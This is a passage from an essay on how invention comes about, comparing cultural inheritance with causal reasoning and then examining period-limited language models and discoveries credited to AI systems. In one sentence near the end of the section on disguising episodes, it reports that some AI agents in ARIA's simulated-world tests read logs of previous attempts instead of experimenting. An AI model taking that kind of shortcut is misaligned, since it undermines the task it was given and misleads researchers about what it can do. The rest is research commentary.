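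Crew size complicates the comparison between Franklin and Amundsen, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. Boyd and colleagues describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, and its inhabitants lived in small groups. Franklin's crew might have starved even with Netsilik training.

*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a philosophical critique, calls stories like Burke's "compelling motivational narratives", which seems about right. Nobody has a complete list of stranded parties, so we can't say what share coped, and those that coped would be less famous. The disasters do refute the view that intelligent people can work out how to survive in any habitat within a year or two, but we can learn little from them about how people would fare with more time and food. People had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000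 years ago, and the first of them can't have had local teachers. They presumably brought skills from slightly milder country and adapted them over many generations.

### Pinker's case for causal reasoning

A year before Boyd and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Steven Pinker defended a different explanation of how people came to live almost everywhere. In *The cognitive niche*, he argued that plants and animals can change their defences only by evolving, whereas people can reason about cause and effect and devise a new trap or poison within a lifetime. They do this with intuitive theories of how objects, living things and other minds behave.

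One of his examples is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon watched among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They smoked it with material from old termite nests, sealed the other entrances where smoke came out, and listened at the ground for movement. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. He pulled the vine out and laid it along the ground to measure the distance. They dug there and found the armadillo.

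Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. The termite fuel looks inherited and the vine looks improvised, though Chagnon's account doesn't show whether someone had used a vine before. The example fits both theories, because the hunters used inherited technique to find the right burrow and a good idea to reduce the digging.

Pinker, like Boyd and colleagues, accepts that people are clever and learn from one another. They disagree about whether those who use and improve a technique generally understand it. Pinker holds that somebody works out why a technique is better and passes the reason on. Boyd and colleagues expect people to copy whatever successful people do, often without knowing which parts matter. In Fiji, for instance, pregnant women avoid several fish that often carry toxins, but they give quite different explanations for these shared taboos.

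Copying isn't enough either, because somebody has to come up with the things worth copying. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this with a simple model. While copiers are rare, they do better than people who learn for themselves, because they avoid the effort of learning. As they become common, more of them copy from other copiers, and their knowledge is more often out of date when the environment changes. Their advantage shrinks until the two strategies do equally well, at which point the average person is no better off than if nobody copied. Boyd and colleagues conclude that culture makes a population more capable only if it does more than save effort, for example by letting people start from their predecessors' best work and improve it a little.

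### Skills that small groups lost

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland apparently failed to reinvent useful tools they had lost, which suggests that people can't easily reason their way to such tools. In Boyd and colleagues' account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found none of these tools, although caribou and fish were plentiful. The Polar Inuit remembered that the tools existed but couldn't make them. In about 1862 migrants arrived from Baffin Island and showed them how. The Polar Inuit took up the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

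This is better evidence than the explorers' deaths, because the Polar Inuit were experts on their own habitat, had forty years, and knew what they were trying to make. They had the need and most of the materials for recombination but lacked the procedure. It is still a single case, and a small, hungry population has few people to spare for experiments.

Tasmania is far more disputed. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and Boyd and colleagues cite the later simplification of its tools as another loss through isolation. Henrich proposed a model of this in 2004. Suppose that *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person alive. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, and *β* measures how much. The best of the *N* copies then differs from the original, on average, by

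−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

If this is positive, the skill improves from one generation to the next, and if negative, it decays. Keeping the skill going takes 31 learners when *α* is four times *β*, and about 616 when *α* is seven times *β*. A shrinking or isolated population should therefore lose its most difficult skills and keep the simple ones.

Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on how risky their environment is than on how many people there are. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record doesn't support a general link between population size and complex tools. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because Tasmanians seem to have given up bone tools and fishing about eight thousand years after the sea rose. They may have found other food more rewarding.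 The Polar Inuit took up their old tools again as soon as they could, which suggests that they had needed them, but there is no comparable evidence for Tasmania.

### Groups that share too much

A population's knowledge is spread among its members. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes research on the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa who use 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew all of them. Who talks to whom therefore affects what people can build.

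In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had participants combine ingredients to make a virtual remedy against a spreading virus. According to *Collective minds*, participants worked in networks of six. In some networks, all six could see one another's solutions throughout, while in others they worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that none of the fully connected participants found the most complex remedies, but 58% of those in partly connected groups did.

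The partly connected groups did better because they had more varied solutions to combine. Suppose, for example, that there are two promising lines of work and the best remedy needs a part from each. If all six people follow whoever succeeds first, they end up on one line. If three pairs each pick a line at random, there is a 75% chance that both lines are explored, and when members change places they can combine the results.

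The benefit of limited sharing depends on the task. If a single line of work led all the way to the best remedy, sharing every success would be faster. In the simulations of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the average payoff was highest with a moderate number of links, but the most advanced level that anyone reached kept rising as links were added. Derex and Boyd gave their participants the ingredients, so their experiment shows how groups search a predetermined set of combinations but doesn't test whether they would have thought of the ingredients themselves.

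*The foundations of the human cultural niche* reports a related experiment in which groups made more complex objects than individuals working for the same length of time, though individual reasoning was also important. Some players could see exactly which resources had gone into a successful object and repeat the recipe, while others had to infer the missing parts. Inheriting a design therefore takes more reasoning when people have only the finished product to go on, which was roughly the Polar Inuit's position with their memories of a bow.

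### A wheel that improved without understanding

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested the disagreement with Pinker directly in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries, and the next person saw the last two arrangements and the speeds they produced.

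Two things determine the speed. Moving the weights towards the axle lowers the wheel's moment of inertia, *I*, its resistance to being spun. For a balanced wheel of mass *m* and radius *R* on a slope of angle *θ*, the acceleration is

*a* = *g* sin *θ* / (1 + *I*/(*mR*²))

so a wheel with all its mass at the rim gains speed only half as fast as one with all its mass at the centre. The other factor is the starting position of the centre of mass. If it starts high, the wheel gets an extra push as the heavy side falls. These two factors pull against each other, because raising the centre of mass means leaving some weight away from the axle.

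After their tries, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs tested their understanding of inertia, and five tested their understanding of the centre of mass. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the predictions did not improve. In another version, participants could also write down their theory for the next person. Derex and colleagues found that this had no noticeable effect on the pace of improvement. Most people wrote about a single factor, and those who inherited such a theory explored fewer kinds of arrangement.

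The wheel experiment is good evidence that a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. But the wheel is a favourable case for blind improvement, because each try is quick and gives an exact speed. Burke could not have tested nardoo this way. Five tries are also too few for most people to separate two interacting causes, so the experiment may understate what reasoning contributes over a working life. The result may also be fragile, because when François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021, they found that understanding did increase along with the wheel's speed. They concluded that technical reasoning matters for this kind of progress.

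### Combining games

The most extensive data on how people choose combinations come from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which only 3,452, or 1.3%, produce anything. Researchers can therefore list the whole adjacent possible, meaning every new element a player could make next, which they can never do outside a game.

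In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players to combine elements into new ones. Players made an average of 158 attempts and found 51 elements, clearly more than a program that combined elements at random. The researchers explain this partly by what they call empowerment, the number of further elements that a new one makes possible. For example, the element "human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to one. They estimated the value of a pair by multiplying the chance that it works by the expected empowerment of the result. This value predicted players' choices better than a tendency to try neglected elements did, although both played a role. Much of the effect came from players picking pairs that seemed likely to work. Among pairs that seemed about equally likely to work, empowerment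 still had an effect, but a much smaller one.

The researchers then compared versions of the game with and without meaningful names and pictures. In *Tiny Alchemy*, 97 people played a similar game with ordinary names and pictures. In *Tiny Pixels*, 98 others played with the same underlying combinations, but the pictures were scrambled and the elements had names like "Vode" and "Flut". Players found 89 elements on average in *Tiny Alchemy* and 28 in *Tiny Pixels*, where the preference for empowering elements disappeared.

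The gap of 89 to 28 elements exaggerates how much meaning helped with each choice, because people in the meaningful version also kept playing about three times as long. Dividing the averages gives roughly one new element for every five attempts with meaning and one for every six without. New elements get harder to find as the game goes on, so meaning must have helped with each choice more than these rates suggest, but it also helped by keeping people interested.

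The game was hardly a new domain for its players, even though they had never seen its rules. They already knew what fire does to earth, and one man from much the same culture had decided which combinations should work. Brändle and colleagues reply that other players shared his intuitions. They did, but we would expect that if they had all inherited the same ideas. The game can't show how much players learned from other people and how much from seeing for themselves what fire does. But it does show that people who lose their prior knowledge also lose their sense of which inventions will lead to more inventions.

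In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave the same game to language models. In 500 attempts, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 found 9 and 25 elements, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 35, and its reasoning model o1 found 177. People found 42 within their first 500 attempts, but most stopped long before that, so the models had more chances. Only o1 gave much weight to empowerment. In the larger Llama model, signals related to how often an element had been used were strongest near the beginning of the computation, while those related to empowerment appeared only near the end. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model settles on a choice before taking future usefulness into account.

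All four models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Players had also been posting lists of working combinations online for years. If o1's training data included such lists, it may have recalled some of its 177 elements. GPT-4o probably had similar training data but found only a fifth as many, so recall alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A version of the game with scrambled names, like *Tiny Pixels*, would be a better test.

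*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) compared 35 models with 75 people on tasks that involved linking or blending concepts. The models gave factually sound associations 59% of the time, compared with 22% for people. They gave valid analogies 53% of the time, compared with 33% for people, and valid blends 43% of the time, compared with 13%. People did worse mainly because they often failed to find a connection that held up. These tasks reward broad knowledge of existing concepts, which models get from their training texts, so the scores are weak evidence of how either group would cope in a domain nobody has written about.

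### Scientists at work

Participants in these experiments were mostly beginners who spent about an hour on a puzzle. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied experienced scientists instead. He followed four molecular biology laboratories for a year, sitting in on their meetings and reading their drafts, as xcorr's *how real science labs work* (2014) describes. He reported that the scientists used analogies constantly, nearly all of them from closely related subjects, such as a similar gene in another organism. They seldom used analogies from distant fields, although histories of science are full of them.

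Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, add that scientists often compared things by their underlying structure, whereas people in laboratory experiments tend to notice surface resemblances. This matters for the dispute between Pinker and Boyd, since scientists seem to reason better about causes within their own field partly because they have inherited so much knowledge about it. Experiments with beginners may therefore make reasoning look weaker than it is, but they may also fairly represent people who, like Burke, enter a domain with nothing useful to reason from.

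Distant analogies may also help less than expected. In one professional design team's brainstorming, ideas that followed a distant analogy were more similar than usual to the ideas just before them, although the team had more ideas overall.

### How much was inherited

Nobody has measured how much inherited knowledge, reasoning, and trial and error each contribute in the same people. The shares wouldn't add up to 100% anyway, because people reason with inherited concepts and use reasoning to decide what to try. It is more useful to ask which one people needed most. To survive in the Arctic or the Australian desert, they most needed inherited knowledge, since able and motivated people failed without it. For the wheel, they most needed repeated trials, provided each person could start from the previous person's best arrangement. The evidence for causal reasoning is weaker, partly because few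 experiments gave people enough time or information to reason with. Causal reasoning probably matters most for choosing a goal and ruling out hopeless attempts.

Boyd and colleagues report that when guns arrived in West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak by trailing a line behind it, which didn't work. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, copying the rudders of European ships, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters imitated him with even cruder plates, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates worked, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into a proper keel. Reimer understood the problem and knew where to look for a part, but his imitators found the right position for it by accident.

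## Language models trained only on old texts

Nobody can list everything that Jens Reimer or a player of *Little Alchemy 2* had inherited from their culture, so experiments with people can't show what someone would discover from a known stock of culture. Language models make this possible in principle, because their developers choose the texts they learn from. Developers can train a model only on texts written before a chosen date, describe the evidence that scientists had at the time, and see whether it makes the discoveries that people made later. These models are called "vintage" or "historical". If one of them made a famous discovery, the old texts and the evidence must have been enough for it, provided that neither contained any later knowledge.

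### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he would give a system all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He expects a system to pass within a decade. In 2025 the AI researcher Thomas Wolf had suggested a similar test for modern models, in which researchers would try them on a recent discovery they should not yet know about and see whether they ask the right questions.

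A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. The texts would include Einstein's 1907 paper on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which is the step hardest to explain as recombination, and his 1911 argument from it that gravity bends light. The model would still have to find the curved geometry and the final equations. But Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's premises, and denies only that it could come up with those premises, so testing that claim requires a cutoff before 1907.

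In a stricter form of the test, the developers submit their system before a committee of experts chooses the discovery and assembles the texts, so nobody can design the system around the answer. The experts describe the problems that were open at the time, without drawing attention to facts that turned out to matter. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that people could have done then, the experts supply it or have someone do the experiment. They do this because many discoveries depended on new observations, such as Mendel's counts of peas, which a model could not have learned from texts published before 1866. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

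### The models so far

Nobody has trained anything close to a leading modern model on old texts alone. Many of the existing models trained this way are hobby projects. Hayk Grigorian, a student, trained TimeCapsuleLLM on 90 gigabytes of London texts from 1800 to 1875, and Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* notes that its output isn't consistently coherent. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest such model its developers knew of in April 2026. They trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931.

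In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and compared it with several other language models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Tokens of text | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | – | 30% | 22% |
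| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | – | 37% | 24% |
| Hla's GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | – | – |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | – | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% | 28% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | – | 77% | 52% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some questions assume knowledge from after 1900, so the scores understate what models trained on old texts can do. Even so, a model that does poorly on school science is unlikely to make a revolutionary discovery in physics.

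To find out how much the age of the texts matters, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to poor scans. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

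Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. It solved some problems, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and one of those could easily contain the right change of sign by luck.

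A bigger weakness for the Einstein test is that talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English. Einstein's papers and Christoffel's work on curved spaces were in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita wrote in Italian and French. An English model with a cutoff of 1911 would lack many of the components that Einstein and Grossmann used. TypewriterLM's training texts are also mostly books from Harvard's library, and only 0.13% of the texts are Royal Society papers.

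In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said that they were training a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. *SciTBERT* (October 2026) introduces a family of small models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web pages. These models learn to fill in missing words and don't write answers, so they can't propose a theory, but they could make it easier to check predictions of discoveries like those of Tshitoyan and colleagues.

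### What a model from 1900 said about light

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the Einstein test. He trained a model only on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to derive quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of Philip Ball's 2026 *Nature* article on such experiments, reports that Hla told the model about effects physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

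The model's best answer on the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy, now called photons. Most of the other answers failed. They sounded like physics, but the model was usually imitating the phrasing of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

The answer about pulses may be an imitation too. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays are a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. If his lecture or a report of it was among the training texts, the model only had to move the idea from X-rays to light. That would be a respectable recombination, but the answer leaves out the most important part of Einstein's proposal, which is that each packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency.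 This relation lets one predict how fast the electrons will leave the metal, which the idea of independent pulses alone does not.

People who grade such answers today know about photons, so they will notice one sentence that resembles a description of them among dozens that don't. A physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to pick it out. Graders could reduce this bias by scoring only predictions that an experiment could check, or by also looking for phrases that resemble theories that turned out to be false. If the model produces those phrases just as often, the ones that resemble correct theories are weak evidence that it anticipated them.

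The lift thought experiment is an even bigger problem, because Einstein used it to arrive at the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A model that is given the lift and then outputs that the two are equivalent has done little more than complete Einstein's reasoning.

Hla's later model may suit special relativity better. *GPT-1905*, which describes the model, says its knowledge includes Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work but not relativity or the photon. Lorentz published his 1904 formulas in English, but the model may still lack them because they appeared in a journal and Hla trained it on books and newspapers.

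### How later knowledge gets in

Period-limited models are designed to be what Levine and colleagues call "contamination-free by construction", but talkie does not yet meet that standard. Its training texts were supposed to end in 1930, yet when an early version was asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his New Deal laws. The final version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

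Leakage has many sources. Library catalogues give wrong dates, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Scanned pages carry library stamps and web addresses, and TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Newer transcription software is more accurate on bad scans, but it is a modern language model, and Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts into the text.

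Teaching a model to hold a conversation can let in more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern model, Claude, to rate talkie's answers and practise conversations with it. They accept that this shaped talkie's behaviour, and an earlier version came out of the process answering in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their training examples to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

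Researchers measure leakage partly by surprise. A language model gives every possible text a probability *P*. If the text is *b* bytes long (a byte is roughly one letter), the surprise per byte is

−log₂(*P*) / *b*

A description of 100 letters with a surprise of 1.2 is about a million times less probable than one with a surprise of 1.0. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It was higher for events after 1930, rising most for those of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off. Luo and colleagues measured surprise at 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Period-limited models showed higher surprise at events after their cutoffs, but a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

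Surprise is an average, so it shows whether the cutoff worked overall but will miss particular leaks. It rose for talkie even though the model had learned about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues therefore also test models with 1,744 questions that a modern model can answer. Each question describes an event and asks what it was and when it happened. If a period-limited model gives the right year for an event after its cutoff, its training data probably included text about that event.

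Neither measure is enough for the Einstein test, because a model could know nothing about any later war and still have read one modern introduction to an old physics book. A thousand-token summary of relativity would be less than four parts in a billion of talkie's training text. One reading might not teach the model the theory, but it could make the right idea slightly more likely to appear, and an experimenter who runs the model thousands of times would eventually see it. Before any test, someone would need to question the model about the later history of the subject being tested.

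### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a powerful modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much cheaper than training one only on old texts, but it is a poor substitute. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three modern models a cutoff date and asked them questions they could answer correctly without a cutoff. When the question was directly about a later event, a simple instruction to respect the date worked 65 to 81% of the time. When later events affected the answer only indirectly, the models gave the right answer for the date 39 to 62% of the time.

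Asking the models to reason step by step often made this worse. GPT-4o's score on the indirect questions fell from 51% to 25%, perhaps because reasoning made it bring up relevant facts from after the cutoff. The best instructions, which had the models restate the cutoff and recall dated facts first, raised the scores to between 59% and 71%. These instructions fail most on long reasoning about a question that later knowledge affects, and making a discovery takes that kind of reasoning. Newer models may follow them better, but a model that knows relativity and acts out discovering it would write much the same text as one that really discovered it.

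### Disguising the episode

Another approach is to let the model keep its knowledge but hide which discovery it is looking at. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn known discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms of their fields. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment that compares named versions of cases with disguised versions, in which arbitrary names replace the originals. A model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two candidate theories was the reinterpretation, meaning the one that makes the same predictions with less structure, as Einstein's relativity makes the same predictions as Lorentz's theory without the ether. The model judged each case twelve times in each version.

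| Case | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two cases made up for the test | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well when it had the names, but without them it did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Relativity was the exception because its formula contains 1/√(1 − *v*²), which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 disguised trials (35%).

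The paper concludes that the model behaves as if it were recalling rather than judging on these five cases, and doesn't claim that this holds more widely. The made-up cases are a problem for even this limited conclusion. The model can't have read how they ended, yet it scored 83% on them with names and 25% without. Meaningful words must therefore have helped it in some way other than by prompting it to recall history. Meaningful names similarly helped the players of *Tiny Alchemy*. The experiment is good evidence that success on a named historical case proves little, but weaker evidence that the model can't judge theories.

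Researchers can also avoid history altogether. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) has AI agents work out hidden rules of simulated worlds that no book describes. But in early runs where old logs were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting.

### What failure and success would mean

The failures so far are weak evidence about whether models can make discoveries, because small models fail at much easier tasks. Researchers could learn more from a failure by giving a similar model of the same size, trained on modern texts, an equally hard problem from after its own training cutoff. If that model also fails, the cause is probably the size or training of the models, not the age of the texts.

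Even much larger period-limited models may not settle the question. If Levine and colleagues are right that a trillion tokens of old text would produce something like the original ChatGPT, there may not be enough surviving text to train a model that matches today's best unless training methods improve. General relativity is also an extreme target, because every other physicist in 1911 had access to the same literature and none of them found the theory independently. A system could be as good as nearly all of them and still fail to find it.

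Multiples would be a better place to start. Kantorovich and Dantzig each worked out linear programming after 1930, with little contact between their countries, so it would be a fair test for a model with talkie's cutoff. Researchers could run the model thousands of times and count its successes to estimate *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, which Price and Simonton could only infer from lists. This would be the model's *p* and not a person's, but it should be higher for multiples than for apparent singletons if multiples follow more easily from the existing literature. If a model can't reach the multiples, we would learn nothing new from its failure to find relativity.

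It would be impressive if a model trained only on old texts arrived at a later theory, but the experimenter might deserve part of the credit. Suppose that physicists knew of a hundred puzzling facts and that five of them were the key to a new theory. There are about 75 million ways to choose five facts from a hundred, so an experimenter who puts the right five in the prompt has already done a large part of the search. The key fact for general relativity was that all bodies fall at the same rate, which hardly anyone considered a puzzle. Mercury's orbit did look like a puzzle, but The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports Zahavy's view that a system designed to reduce errors would have invented another planet to explain it.

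An experimenter can limit this help by taking the evidence from sources written before anyone knew the answer. For a test with a cutoff of 1906, the experimenter could give the model every open problem listed in the physics textbooks and review articles of the previous ten years, in the original wording. If the model succeeded only when someone shortened the list to the few facts that mattered, that would show that it could reach Einstein's result from those facts, but not that it could have picked them out itself.

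## Discoveries claimed for AI systems: new, recombined or rediscovered

Researchers who train period-limited models know roughly what those models were trained on, but nobody knows this for the modern systems that companies now credit with discoveries. These systems were trained on much of the published literature, can often search the rest, and may also have been trained on what their users typed. To judge a claim, one has to establish, as a historian does with Mendel or Shannon, exactly what the system found, which components it had, who else had the result, and whether information could have passed between them and the system.

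### Google's co-scientist and an unpublished hypothesis

In February 2025 Google introduced AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model that work together to propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. They study stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria in shells like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The question was how the same stretches get into different species when most phages infect only one or a few. The team had found that the DNA makes its own shells but fits them with tails from various phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. In two days, co-scientist produced five hypotheses and ranked this one first. Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did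 not.

Earlier publications explain the success better than a leak would. In 2023 the same team had reported that this DNA takes its tails from phages, and *New Scientist* found in March 2025 that co-scientist had that paper to work from. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print, but scattered. Co-scientist still had to infer that the tails could come from the phages of other species. That inference did recombine existing findings, but it was a short step because co-scientist had just been asked how the DNA gets into other species.

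The Imperial team and co-scientist therefore did not reach the hypothesis independently, since co-scientist started from one of the team's papers. The team had also shown experimentally that the hypothesis was true, while co-scientist had only proposed it.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of those marked "open". Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had solved the problems. This was useful to him but was not a mathematical discovery.

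Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind then measured how often this happens in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (January 2026). They ran a system on 700 of Erdős's open problems. Experts graded 200 of its most promising answers and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős could hardly have intended. Of the remaining 13, five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

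Eight of the 13 cases (62%) were already in print, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 86%. The other five are only "seemingly" new, because a search can't prove that nobody has published a result before.

The study also warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without any sign that it has done so. A person who rediscovers a theorem can say whether they had read the earlier paper, and historians can look for the paper in that person's library. A model's account of where a proof came from is very weak evidence. An old proof in a model's output could therefore be rediscovered or reproduced from its training data, and only someone with access to that data could tell which.

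Later counts look better for the models. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that a public tally kept by the mathematician Terence Tao listed eight problems on which models had made real progress of their own and six on which they had found earlier work and built on it. The share of new results would probably rise even if the models did not improve, because each search leaves fewer forgotten solutions to find.

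A solution to a famous problem is also easier to recognize as new, because a forgotten earlier solution is much less likely when generations of specialists have looked for one. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. By contrast, each of the 706 results OpenAI released at once in October needs its own literature search before anyone can count it as new.

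### Navier–Stokes: the inherited method

The most important case so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For an incompressible fluid with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* and an outside force *f*, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

The left side of the equation is the acceleration of the fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side contains the pressure, the friction that tends to smooth out the motion, and the outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. One is to settle whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Under the official rules, one can either prove that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, or find a breakdown under a smooth outside force.

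The force makes a breakdown look deceptively easy to construct. One can choose a motion that breaks down and rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²*u*

Usually this force also becomes infinite, which amounts to imposing the breakdown through the force. To solve the problem, the terms on the right must grow without limit but cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth.

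Most of the method existed before any AI system worked on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Most specialists used computer simulations to look for breakdowns, but they built them by hand from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. The missing step was to build a similar series whose combined force stayed smooth.

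### Two teams and a rumour

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent most of a year on this programme in their own time, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument.

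OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much shorter effort. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, so they started an unreleased model on all the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. A group of nearly 100 agents unexpectedly found a breakdown of the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof came 88 hours after the start.

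| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| 22 August | They verify their Euler proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins to train the new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and launches its agents |
| 5 September | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Buckmaster announces the Euler result just before midnight |
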